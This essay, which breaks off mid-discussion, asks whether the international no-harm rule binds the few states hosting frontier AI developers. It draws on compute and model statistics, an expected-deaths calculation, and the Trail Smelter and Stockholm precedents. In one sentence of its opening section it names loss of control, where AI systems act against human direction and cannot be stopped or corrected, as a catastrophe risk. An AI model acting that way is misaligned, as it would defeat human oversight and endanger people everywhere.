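# Cross-border risk from AGI development and the international no-harm rule

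## Who builds frontier AI, who is exposed, and what the no-harm rule says

The no-harm rule, also called the duty of prevention, requires a state to prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to other states. It goes back to an arbitration, which ended in 1941, over fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States. Courts and governments have since applied it to shared rivers, nuclear tests and the climate. The rule might also apply to AI, because the companies that build the most capable systems work in a handful of states, while a catastrophe from those systems could reach every country. Whether the states that host these companies owe this duty to the rest of the world is an open question.

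Several of these companies have declared the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a system that counted as frontier AI in 2023 would not count today. One way frontier AI might do worldwide damage is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human direction and people cannot stop or correct them. Another is misuse, for instance by a group that gets a model's help in making a pathogen. A developer state is one on whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction, companies develop frontier AI. An exposed state hosts no frontier developer but would suffer if frontier AI caused a catastrophe.

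### The argument

The case for applying the rule to AI runs like this:

1. The development of frontier AI carries some risk of a worldwide catastrophe.
2. A few states host that development and permit it.
3. The other states neither decide on it nor consent to it.
4. A state may not let its territory be used to cause serious harm in other states.
5. So the developer states owe the other states something.

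The claim about risk is deliberately weak because it includes no figure. Anyone who rejects it outright has to be more confident that the systems are safe than some of the people selling them. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has publicly put the chance of things going very badly at more than ten per cent. The claim that a few states host the work can be checked by counting, although the result depends a good deal on what is counted.

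The claim about consent needs qualifying, because many people in exposed states use AI, often at higher rates than people in developer states. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) found that more than 1.2 billion people had used AI tools in under three years, and that the United Arab Emirates (59.4 per cent), Singapore (58.6), Norway (45.3) and Ireland (41.7) led the world in adoption without developing frontier models. A developer state accused of imposing a risk would surely point to those customers. But they have no vote on what a foreign laboratory trains next, and buying a product is only weak consent to the risks of building its successor.

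The argument depends mostly on its legal premise, but that premise is about harm, while the opening premise is only about risk. The argument therefore needs a version of the rule that binds a state before any harm occurs. The conclusion is also vague. "Something" could mean a warning, domestic safety rules, consultation with other governments or a halt to the work, and only the detailed content of the rule can settle which. Whether the arrangement is unjust, regardless of the law, is a separate moral question.

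### Which states build the models

Counts of AI models by country usually start from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. It lists "notable" models, meaning those that advanced the state of the art, drew many citations or had historical importance. Using this database, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with 5. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each.

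Those numbers cover selected places and add up to 89, while the database lists 95 models for the year, so a handful are unaccounted for. Even if each missing model came from a different state, more than 170 of the 193 UN members would have produced none. The database is also hand-picked rather than exhaustive. A model counts for a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author at an institution there, so a joint project can count for more than one country.

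Companies made 87 of the 95 models and universities made one. OpenAI made the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. LG AI Research released four, which is most of South Korea's total, so a decision by that one company could end South Korea's status as a frontier AI developer.

The British figure depends on how laboratories are assigned to countries. Google DeepMind, one of the few leading laboratories, has its head office in London. Yet Stanford HAI's tally of organisations lists DeepMind's research under Google, a Californian company, and the country chart shows only one model for Britain. The United Kingdom is an exposed state with many AI researchers if ownership decides the matter, but a developer state if the place of work does. The no-harm rule covers activities under a state's jurisdiction or control, and a lawyer would hesitate to exempt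 Britain because a laboratory in London falls under British jurisdiction regardless of who owns it.

Other definitions of the frontier produce different lists. Microsoft ranked the 200 best models and found that they came from only seven countries: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. It estimated that China trailed the American frontier by less than six months and Israel, the last of the seven, by 11 months. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a running count of large-scale models that goes back several years, uses a lower threshold and so includes more models. It attributes over half of them to the United States, a quarter to China, 45 to the European Union and 41 to the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom's count therefore varies from one model to 41, depending on the definition.

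A higher bar leaves fewer states in the field. The EU's AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations because they may pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI had identified over 30 such models by June 2025, and has warned that any such threshold will catch more and more models unless regulators keep raising it. Poleg, a commentator on technology, added up the estimated training computation in Epoch's database, splitting multinational models equally between their countries, and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it by August 2026.

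The high bar seems better for an argument about catastrophe, because the worry is about the most capable systems, not the two-hundredth best. But the 11-month lag complicates this if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help an amateur make a pathogen. Within a year of one state reaching that level, several others will host systems that can do the same, so the list of developer states will start short and soon grow. If only the newest systems are dangerous, the list will stay very short.

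### Who has the computing power

Training and running frontier models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, whose capacity is called compute. Compute is easier to trace than models because chips pass through customs. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production figures to put the American share of all AI compute delivered since 2022 at 72 per cent. China's share is about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes itself.

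The gap has been widening. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taipei news article on the same data, that the United States acquired 78 per cent of the compute added by all countries in the first half of 2026. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the world's new capacity doubles every nine months, so the latest purchases soon exceed all earlier ones combined. China holds about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but a smaller share of compute, because its chips are on average much weaker, partly as a result of American export controls.

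*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also put the United States' share of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers at about three quarters and China's at 15 per cent, with Britain, Germany and Japan reduced to marginal roles. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) reported that China had three of some 60 of the largest AI data centres finished or under construction in July 2026. Epoch AI estimates that one of the largest Chinese sites, Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

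The Chinese figures are the least certain of these because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" into China by the end of 2025, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. If the customs-based share omitted all 660,000, China's share would be roughly 15 per cent instead of 10, and it would still be a distant second.

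Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips, which is less than any one of the top American firms.

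OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from cloud providers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading developers had in use in December 2025: about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The margins of error are wide, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. All five developers belong to companies with headquarters in the United States.

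A data centre can be located in one state, owned by a company from a second and used from a third, so the law has to specify whether location, ownership or use gives a state a duty. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the big American firms quite often build data centres abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines which countries' companies run 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. It sets out two grounds on which a state can claim legal authority. The territorial principle covers what happens on the state's soil, and the nationality principle covers its citizens and companies wherever they act.

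American companies operated 18 per cent of the 775 projects, but these made up 48 per cent of the total investment. Among projects with a reported use in AI, the American share by value was 56 per cent. Chinese companies operated 8 per cent of the projects and 5 per cent by value. These numbers are rough because the data end in the third quarter of 2024, public information about China is poor, and Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for more than half of the projects. They also warn that control of a data centre depends on enforcement and the company's cooperation, not just on a legal claim.

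Under the no-harm rule, two states can therefore have duties about the same AI system. If an American company trained a dangerous model in a data centre in the Gulf, the host state would have jurisdiction by territory and the United States by nationality. The United States could not dismiss a complaint simply because the chips were elsewhere. The host could not simply dismiss one either, though it might know very little about what its tenant was doing.

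### How many states have nothing

University of Oxford researchers mapped where public clouds, computing services that anyone can rent, offer AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found such facilities in 33 countries. The hardware in 24 of them was good enough to train models, while the other nine could only run finished ones. Brazil was the only South American country on the list, and South Africa the only African one. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives 32 countries for the same research and reports that more than 150 have virtually no access to the compute needed for training.

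The Oxford count makes the United States, China and the European Union look more evenly matched than they are. Of 132 AI-capable sites, it found 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union, but it counted every site equally. The customs data show a less even distribution once sites are weighted. The count also covered only rented public capacity, which excludes private and military machines. On any of the measures, the 150 or so states at the bottom still have no frontier developer and no means of becoming one.

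### States that supply chips or money

A third group fits neither label well. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, although it began operating an expansion in the United States in 2025. Taiwan was not listed separately in the country chart of notable models, but the American and Chinese totals would look very different without it. Other Asian economies sell parts and machines. Worldwide exports of goods that AI depends on doubled from 1.9 trillion dollars in 2014 to 3.8 trillion in 2025, with Asia the leading exporter and the United States the leading importer, according to research by the insurer Allianz Trade summarised in The Asset's *AI rewires trade* (2026). The Gulf states contribute capital, and Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt their investment in AI.

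These suppliers probably do not count as developer states under the current no-harm rule. The rule applies to the activity that causes the harm, and selling chips or buying shares is some distance from training a model. A separate rule of international law prohibits knowingly helping another state to commit a wrong, but it applies only if the state receiving the help commits a wrong, which is the point in dispute. Suppliers matter more politically than legally. Taiwan could slow frontier AI development by withholding chips, and no other exposed state has as much leverage.

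### A worked example

Population figures give a sense of how uneven the exposure is. Suppose that developing AGI carried a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone on Earth, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic and not as an estimate.

The UN projects a world population of 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026, according to StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026). China had 1.4 billion people in 2024, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024), which draws on the same UN revision. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the United States at 342.6 million on 1 July 2026. Together the two countries have about 1.74 billion people, or 21 per cent of the world's population.

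Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A one per cent chance of an event that would kill all 8.30 billion people therefore amounts to 83 million expected deaths. About 17 million of these would be in the United States and China, and 66 million (79 per cent) would be elsewhere.

The choice of 1 per cent does not affect that fraction. Let *p* be the probability, *N* the world's population and *D* the population of the developer states. Expected deaths outside the developer states are *p*(*N* − *D*) and expected deaths overall are *pN*, so *p* cancels and the fraction is (*N* − *D*)/*N*. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million and someone who thinks it is one in three have to agree on the four fifths, though they will disagree about whether it matters.

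The fraction depends on who is counted in *D*. Each state is responsible for its own territory, so in a complaint about American laboratories, people in China count as foreigners and the harm to them is transboundary harm, meaning harm in one state from an activity carried out in another. The table shows the alternatives. Its last row uses Microsoft's seven countries, whose five smaller members add roughly 240 million people.

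| Developer states | Population | Share of humanity | Share of expected deaths elsewhere | Expected deaths elsewhere, at the illustrative 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 0.34 billion | 4% | 96% | 80 million |
| China alone | 1.40 billion | 17% | 83% | 69 million |
| United States and China | 1.74 billion | 21% | 79% | 66 million |
| Microsoft's seven countries | 1.98 billion | 24% | 76% | 63 million |

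The long dispute over whether Britain or France counts as a developer therefore barely affects the result. The result depends much more on which state is accused. In a case against the United States alone, 96 per cent of the expected deaths would occur abroad.

The example covers only a disaster that kills everyone. A smaller disaster, such as an attack on power grids or banks, might fall mainly on rich, heavily networked countries, which would change the fractions. The example also leaves out benefits. If AGI brought new medicines, people in exposed states would presumably get some of them.

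### The legal terms

No treaty that binds both the United States and China requires them to prevent a catastrophe from AI. The argument that they must do so therefore has to rest on customary international law, which is unwritten law binding on states. Lawyers prove a rule of custom by showing that states generally behave in a certain way and that they do so because they believe the law requires it, a belief called opinio juris. Behaviour alone is not enough. Governments almost always send condolences when a foreign head of state dies, but none of them thinks the law requires it.

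Custom binds states even if they have signed no treaty, so it appeals to an exposed state that has no treaty to invoke, but it is hard to prove. Evidence of opinio juris comes from diplomatic statements, votes, legislation and arguments before courts, and there is little of it on AI so far. An exposed state would do better to argue that an existing general rule covers AI development than to claim that a special rule on AI has formed within a few years.

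State responsibility is the law on what follows when a state breaches an obligation. The International Law Commission (ILC), the UN expert body that drafts statements of international law, set out the main rules in 2001. A state is responsible if an act or omission is legally attributable to it and breaches a duty it owes. It must then end any continuing breach and make full reparation for the injury.

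Under the rules of attribution, a state's own conduct includes what its ministries, armies, courts and police do. It usually excludes what a private company does, unless the company exercises public powers or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. OpenAI's decisions, for example, are not attributed to the United States just because the company has its offices in California. Since companies produce more than nine tenths of notable models, attribution seems at first to be a serious obstacle to holding states responsible.

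The no-harm rule avoids the obstacle because it applies to the state's own conduct toward the company, such as whether it had rules, enforced them, or ignored what the company was doing. A failure to regulate is the state's own omission, so nobody needs to attribute the company's acts to the state. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Besson, 2023) distinguishes a state's responsibility for its own negligence from its responsibility for private conduct that the law attributes to it.

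International law judges a state's efforts to prevent harm by the standard of due diligence, which requires proper effort but not success. The Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) describes due diligence as adopting appropriate rules and measures and enforcing them with adequate vigilance against public and private operators.

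The standard varies with circumstances. The Institute of International Law lists the probability and degree of the risk, the state of scientific knowledge, the available technology, relevant international standards and the means of the particular state. Where the harm may be serious or irreversible, it adds a duty to take precautions. Besson's overlapping list includes how far the state controls the source of the danger and how vulnerable the people at risk are. Most of these factors count against a rich state that hosts the leading laboratories and has heard their executives describe the danger. The factor that could most help such a state's defence is scientific knowledge, since experts still disagree about how likely a loss of control is.

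The Institute's resolution defines risk to include "a low probability of disastrous impacts" as well as a high probability of significant ones. That definition fits AI closely, since under it a state could not dismiss a danger merely because it was unlikely. But the Institute is a learned society whose resolutions are not binding, and this one covers only the environment of the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace, not harm to people inside another state. It shows how leading international lawyers now describe the duty of prevention in one field, and an advocate for exposed states would have to argue by analogy that the duty extends to harm from AI.

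The no-harm rule requires due diligence, so it is a duty of conduct, not a duty of result. A state breaches a duty of result if it fails to achieve the required outcome, however hard it tried. For example, a state that promised to destroy its chemical weapons by a certain date is in breach if it still has some the day after. A duty of conduct is more like a doctor's duty to a patient, where a careful doctor has done nothing wrong even if the patient dies. Similarly, a developer state that tested, licensed and inspected AI with proper care would not have broken the no-harm rule even if a catastrophe followed. It is harder to say whether a careless state breaks the rule before any harm occurs, and the answer matters a great deal for a risk of this kind.

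Responsibility for a breach also differs from liability without one, under which a state or company pays for damage simply because its own dangerous activity caused it. States accept this kind of liability only by treaty, and rarely. The best example is the Space Liability Convention of 1972, under which a state that launches a space object pays for any damage the object does on the ground, however careful the launch was. No such treaty exists for AI, so an exposed state would have to prove a lack of care. Even with a treaty, compensation would be of little use after a catastrophe on the scale of the worked example, because nobody would be left to claim it.

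## The Trail Smelter arbitration

The no-harm rule began with a dispute over a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, in a gorge of the Columbia River seven miles north of the American border. The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada had run it since 1906. Smelting ores that contain sulphur releases sulphur dioxide, a gas that injures plants. In 1925 and 1927 the company built two stacks 409 feet high and raised its output, and by 1930 it was emitting about 10,000 tons of sulphur a month, more than twice as much as in 1924. The gas drifted down the valley into Stevens County, Washington, where about 1,100 people lived in and around the town of Northport, farming and cutting the remaining timber. These figures come from the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), which reprints the arbitration treaty and the two awards that followed.

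### From complaint to treaty

A farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that its fumes were doing damage and paid some farmers. In August 1928 residents formed an association whose members could not settle without its directors' consent, and the individual settlements stopped.

The farmers could not easily sue. McCaffrey (2006), in *Of paradoxes, precedents, and progeny*, describes the dispute as essentially private and blames an old English rule of civil procedure for the national courts' inability to resolve it. Under that rule, courts in British Columbia would not hear claims for damage to land abroad. The farmers turned to their representatives in Congress, and the American government took up the complaint.

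In 1928 the two governments referred the matter to the International Joint Commission, a standing Canadian-American body that investigates disputes along the border. Its unanimous report, *Injury to property in the State of Washington* (1931), put all damage up to 1 January 1932 at $350,000. The commissioners refused to count lost trade in Northport or the county's lost taxes because they thought those claims too remote. They also recommended that the company keep building plants to turn the sulphur into acid, at a cost the company estimated at more than $10 million, until the fumes did no damage in the United States. For that purpose, they excluded from "damage" occasional harm from gas that unusual weather carried over the border. The report was not binding. The United States did not accept the exclusion, and in February 1933 it complained that the damage was continuing.

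The governments signed a convention in Ottawa on 15 April 1935. Canada agreed to pay the $350,000 and to submit the dispute over the period after 1931 to three arbitrators: Charles Warren, an American, Robert Greenshields, a Canadian, and Jan Hostie, a Belgian, who served as chairman. According to Murray, in *The Trail Smelter Case*, Canada had never before controlled an international arbitration from complaint to settlement without going through the British government.

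The arbitrators had to decide whether the smelter had caused damage in Washington since the start of 1932 and what Canada owed for it. They also had to decide whether it must refrain from causing damage in future, what controls it should adopt, and what compensation should follow from those rulings. Canada did not admit in the convention to breaking international law, but it promised to carry out the tribunal's decision. The tribunal took the convention to mean that Canada had "assumed" an international responsibility for the damage.

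### The 1938 award

The United States claimed about $1.85 million for the years after 1931, plus $250,000 in interest, and said the fumes had affected more than 140,000 acres. The tribunal asked first whether there was an injury, then what had caused it, and then how much loss had followed.

Expert witnesses for the United States mostly blamed the gas for the poor state of the forests, while those for Canada mostly blamed insects, drought, fire and bad logging. The best evidence came from automatic recorders that both governments had installed along the valley. These often detected the gas at places miles apart at almost the same moment, which contradicted the belief of witnesses on both sides that it travelled on the ground-level wind. The tribunal concluded that a higher air current carried the gas down the valley and that, on many summer mornings, heat from the rising sun mixed the air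 and brought the gas down to the fields.

In 1938 the arbitrators awarded the United States $78,000, less than 4 per cent of its claim. Of the award, $16,000 was for timber and the rest for farmland and other open land. They rejected the claims for livestock, town property and lost business. They also refused separate damages for the violation of American sovereignty, which the United States had measured by the cost of its own investigations. But once a loss was proven, they followed the US Supreme Court in accepting a reasonable estimate of its size, so that a wrongdoer would not escape payment just because the harm was hard to measure exactly.

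In *Pandemic as Transboundary Harm*, which applies the case to epidemics, Miller (2023) argues that the tribunal cut the award to reflect the farmers' own poor practices. The tribunal's decision gives this only weak support. The arbitrators mentioned that farmers had failed to sow more land, but they then estimated how much the farmers would have sown without the fumes, which looks more like measuring a loss than assigning blame.

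### The principle of 1941

The tribunal postponed its ruling on the smelter's future operation to allow a trial period of research, and gave its final award on 11 March 1941. By then the smelter was emitting well under half as much sulphur as in 1930. The United States asked for another $34,807 for the years since October 1937 but got nothing, because it had not proved that the gas had injured any crops or trees in that time.

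In its 1941 award, the tribunal answered the question about future damage with a now-famous sentence. It held that under international law "no State has the right to use or permit the use of its ..." in a way that causes injury "by fumes" in another state or to people or property there. The case must be "of serious consequence", and there must be "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

The arbitrators set no numerical threshold for serious harm. Clear and convincing evidence is an American standard of proof that falls between the usual civil test, under which a claim need only be more likely true than not, and the criminal test of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Although the duty arose only once serious harm had been shown by clear and convincing evidence, the resulting order was surprisingly strict and covered quite ordinary harm. The smelter had to refrain from causing any fume damage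 for which one private person could recover from another in an American court.

The arbitrators knew of no earlier international decision on air pollution, or even on water pollution. They had many general statements that a state must protect other states from harmful acts by people within its jurisdiction, and Canada did not dispute the principle. The difficulty was deciding which acts counted as harmful. A Swiss case showed that this was a matter of degree. A shooting range in the canton of Aargau endangered the neighbouring canton of Solothurn, and the Swiss Federal Court stopped the shooting. The court let it resume once Aargau had improved the range, although some risk remained, because it considered a demand to remove all danger excessive.

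The tribunal found its closest analogies in the decisions of the US Supreme Court, which hears disputes between American states and treats them as partly sovereign. It reasoned that the same rules should apply at least as strongly between the United States and Canada, unless international law had a contrary rule. The convention also allowed the tribunal to use American law alongside international law, and Canada had already offered in 1934 to accept the principles that American courts applied in such matters.

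In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), the Supreme Court had upheld Georgia's demand that smelters across the state line stop destroying its forests. But the two conditions, serious harm and clear and convincing evidence, came from disputes about sewage. When Missouri sued Illinois over sewage in the Mississippi, the Court required a case "of serious magnitude, clearly and fully proved", and Missouri lost. New York later sued New Jersey over a plan to discharge sewage into New York Bay. The Court required "clear and convincing evidence", a heavier burden than in an ordinary private suit, because one state was asking it to control the conduct of another. New York also lost, because equally reliable experts disagreed about whether the plan would foul the water.

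The New York case concerned harm that had not yet happened, and the Court spoke of a "threatened invasion of rights". The Trail tribunal wrote only of injury. The tribunal's rule therefore comes partly from a case about risk, but in that case disagreement among experts was enough to defeat the complaint.

### A smelter that kept running

The tribunal did not want to close the smelter. It wrote that neither country would gain if farming interests stopped industry or if industry oppressed farmers. During the trial period its two scientific advisers had the gas tracked with balloons and aeroplanes, and they reported their results in 374 pages. The controls in the final award rested on that research:

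- An hourly limit on sulphur ranged from zero to 11 tons, depending on the season, the time of day, the wind and the turbulence of the air.
- In the growing season, if the wind was unfavourable and a recorder between Trail and the border showed at least 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for 40 minutes, the smelter had to cut emissions by four tons an hour. If the air was too still to disperse the gas, it had to stop them.
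- Rain or snow meant a cut of two tons an hour.
- The smelter had to send both governments monthly summaries, and investigators from either country could inspect it.
- From 1943 either government could ask for changes. If the other refused, a scientist from each country would decide, with a third joining them if they disagreed.

The limits did not excuse carelessness, and the smelter had to emit less than they allowed whenever prudence required. But the tribunal rejected an American proposal for automatic payments whenever the gas passed a set concentration, because it would have hampered the smelter unnecessarily. Seven weeks after the award, the advisers noticed that the limits, if applied literally, would often shut down the whole plant. The arbitrators confirmed that they had meant the limits to cover only untreated gas from the roasting plants. The smelter had already found a use for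 much of its sulphur, and in 1940 it captured about 70 per cent of the sulphur that its processes turned into gas.

The award provided for compensation if the fumes caused damage even when the smelter had obeyed every limit, but only once the two governments had agreed how to handle claims. This is stricter than due diligence. The CCDCOE's *Transboundary harm*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law from a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, treats the case as an example of liability without fault. The compensation clause partly supports that reading, but it covered only one smelter under one convention. The guide also quotes the 1941 principle without its two conditions, which makes the rule look much broader than it was.

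### How much authority the case has

Rubin (1971), in *Pollution by Analogy*, warned that relying so heavily on a single precedent leads to overstatement. He argued that the tribunal had not based Canada's liability on the pollution of American air. He was right about the compensation, because Canada had agreed to pay for past damage, and in 1938 the tribunal expressly declined to decide whether Canada would have violated American sovereignty without the convention. But in 1941 it held Canada "responsible in international law for the conduct of the Trail Smelter", with a duty, apart from the convention, to ensure that the smelter was operated lawfully. The no-harm principle therefore supports the tribunal's order on the smelter's future operation, although the convention had already given the tribunal power to impose controls.

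The arbitrators did not explain why a state should answer for a private company, and they did not use the language of attribution or due diligence.

Canada paid for the damage done before 1932 but denied that there had been any afterwards, and the tribunal took years to settle the point. It is therefore only partly true that nobody contested the harm, which is another objection some critics raise, as Bratspies (2006) reports in *Trail Smelter's (Semi) Precautionary Legacy*. A better objection is that the facts were unusually simple. There was one main source and one victim state, the harm had already happened, and instruments could detect the gas. Even so, the United States recovered only a small part of its claim.

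The United States also had reasons to want a moderate rule. It had industry near the border, around Detroit for example, and Canada could have used a stricter rule against it. The tribunal noted that an American company might injure Canadian interests, so both countries should want fair compensation for proven damage and none for unproven claims. A rule that two neighbours shaped to suit them both is weaker evidence of what all states accept.

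The United States won the arbitration, but McCaffrey notes that it has more recently been equivocal about the legal status of the principle behind the award. Its position would matter in any claim about frontier AI. A later claim against the smelter's owner over pollution of the Columbia River went through American courts under American law. E&E News' *U.S. law’s reach at heart of epic cross-border cleanup fight* reports Canada's objection that this violated its sovereignty and threatened relations established by the 1935 agreement.

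Defenders of the principle reply that its authority no longer depends on the arbitration. Miller quotes a critic who calls the case's value as precedent "somewhat inflated", and answers that judicial decisions are only a subsidiary source of international law. The rule binds states as custom, and they have since written it into declarations and treaties. The ILC used it in its articles on preventing transboundary harm, and the ICJ has applied it. Maljean-Dubois (2021), in *The No-Harm Principle as the Foundation of International Climate Law*, calls its customary status "firmly established". Bratspies agrees that the principle has become customary environmental law, though she thinks the arbitration itself has not aged well.

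This reply is convincing on whether the rule exists, but it leaves the rule's scope open. When Bratspies quotes the 1941 sentence, she adds "environmental" in square brackets before "injury" and cuts "by fumes". Miller cuts the same two words and adds nothing, which suits an argument about disease. Both mark their changes, and later law may justify either version, but the arbitrators wrote only about fumes. Support for a wider rule has to come from what states and courts did after 1941.

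A claim about AGI development would lack several features of the Trail case. No developer state has accepted responsibility in advance or agreed to arbitrate. The tribunal could judge the smelter's future from more than a decade of records, but there has been no AGI catastrophe to measure. The possible sources are several companies in more than one state, and the possible victims are in every country. Exposed states have no frontier developers, so they lack the shared interest in a moderate rule that helped Canada and the United States to settle. Governments also have no agreed measure of danger for AI comparable to tons of sulphur an hour.

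## Stockholm Principle 21 and the nuclear cases

In June 1972, governments at the UN Conference on the Human Environment in Stockholm extended the rule about fumes to environmental damage in general. Principle 21 of the 26-principle declaration they adopted recognises states' "sovereign right to exploit their own resources pursuant to their own environmental policies". It also makes states responsible for ensuring that "activities within their jurisdiction or control" do not damage the environment in other states or in places that belong to no state, such as the high seas.

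This wording is broader than the 1941 award in most respects. It covers any activity, and it drops the requirements that the case be of serious consequence and that the injury be established by clear and convincing evidence. "Jurisdiction or control" also covers more than territory. Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor who attended the conference as an observer, thought it included a state's citizens and the ships flying its flag, wherever they act. In *The Stockholm Declaration on the Human Environment*, Sohn (1973) added that it "perhaps" included companies incorporated in the state, but he was more doubtful about their foreign subsidiaries. An American AI company might well use such a subsidiary to run a data centre in the Gulf. The wording is narrower in one respect, since Principle 21 mentions only damage to the environment, while the Trail tribunal spoke of injury to people and property.

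### How governments negotiated Principle 21

Canada, the defendant in the Trail case, became one of the main supporters of the duty. It proposed that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" so as to damage the environment elsewhere, wording close to the tribunal's own. The drafting group at first preferred a duty on each state to conduct "its activities" without causing such damage. Canada then suggested "activities within their jurisdiction or control", which, as Sohn notes, also covered non-governmental activities. Without that change, Principle 21 would be of little use against states whose private companies build frontier AI.

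The sovereignty half owed most to developing countries, which worried that environmental rules would hold back their growth. They could cite UN General Assembly resolutions, going back to 1952, on the right of peoples to use their own natural wealth. Brazil, Egypt and Yugoslavia began a joint draft with the right to exploit resources, and the drafting group accepted a later version that Costa Rica and Zambia also sponsored. The compromise was so fragile that the delegates in Stockholm refused to change it. They rejected both a Brazilian request to delete the words that make the sovereign right subject to the UN Charter and international law and a clarification that the United States wanted.

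The United States then put on record its view that nothing in Principle 21 reduced states' obligation to prevent environmental damage, and that the passage on responsibility affirmed "existing rules" on liability for failing to do so. An exposed state could quote this against the United States as evidence of opinio juris, though the evidence would be limited because the statement is more than fifty years old and concerned the environment.

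Governments were less willing to accept duties to pay or to warn. Canada wanted each state to compensate for environmental damage caused by activities on its territory. Opponents feared that this would make states liable even when they had not been negligent, so Principle 22 only commits states to develop the law on liability further. A draft principle would also have required states to supply information about activities that might seriously affect the environment abroad. Brazil led the opposition because it thought other states could obstruct development by misusing this duty. The conference referred the draft to the General Assembly, which adopted a milder resolution by 114 votes to none. The resolution encourages states to share technical data but does not let the recipients delay a project.

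States also disagreed about nuclear weapons. Peru, with French and Chinese tests in mind, proposed an outright ban on nuclear tests for military purposes. China defended its atmospheric tests as self-defence against the superpowers. The resulting Principle 26 calls on states to "strive" for prompt agreement on eliminating nuclear weapons. It does not mention testing, although Japan declared that it read the text as a ban on tests. The conference condemned nuclear tests in a separate resolution.

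### What changed at Rio

The Stockholm Declaration was not a treaty, so Principle 21 could bind states only if it expressed customary law. Handl (2012), in *Declaration of the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment*, a note for the UN's legal library, reports that some countries at Stockholm still questioned whether it did. He considers its status as customary law beyond doubt today.

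Governments repeated the principle in 1992 at the UN Conference on Environment and Development in Rio de Janeiro. Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration adds "and developmental" to the half about sovereignty, so that states may exploit their resources under their own "environmental and developmental" policies, and leaves the half about damage unchanged. Developing countries had already rejected a longer "Earth Charter" because they thought it put the environment above development. According to Handl, weeks of procedural manoeuvring ended only when Tommy Koh, who chaired the preparatory committee, pushed through his own text.

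The addition allows a government to cite economic growth as a reason for its policies, and a developer state would surely cite the growth it expects from AI. But the duty itself did not change, so economic growth does not excuse damage to other states. *Due Regard for Future Generations?* (Foster 2024) describes the no-harm rule as a corollary of sovereignty. An arbitrator reasoned in 1928 that a state's exclusive authority over its territory carries a duty to protect other states' rights there. On this view, a state cannot answer a complaint about damage abroad just by citing its sovereignty. The part of the principle about sovereignty is also an awkward fit for AI, since the resolutions behind it concerned natural wealth, not software.

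### Consent to the Court's jurisdiction

The obvious place to enforce Principle 21 is the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, the UN's principal court. It decides disputes between states, but only if both sides have consented in one of these ways:

- They can agree to submit a particular dispute, much as Canada and the United States sent the Trail dispute to arbitration.
- They may belong to a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about it to the Court.
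- Each may have made a declaration under Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute, accepting its jurisdiction in advance over disputes with any other state that has done the same. States can attach exceptions to these declarations and can withdraw them.

The Court also gives advisory opinions to UN bodies, which do not depend on any state's consent but are not binding.

### Australia and New Zealand against France

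France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia in six of the seven years from 1966 to 1972. Its main site, Mururoa atoll, is about 6,000 kilometres from the Australian mainland. A UN scientific committee had reported that atmospheric tests spread measurable amounts of radioactive matter around the world. Australia complained that French fallout had landed on its territory, but France said the amount was negligible and endangered nobody's health.

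Australia and New Zealand both sued France on 9 May 1973, according to the International Court of Justice's overview, *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)*. In a claim that resembles the argument about AI, Australia said that fallout it had not consented to violated its sovereignty and impaired its right to decide whether its people should be exposed to radiation from artificial sources. If the Court had accepted this claim, a state could complain of an imposed risk without proving that anyone had fallen ill.

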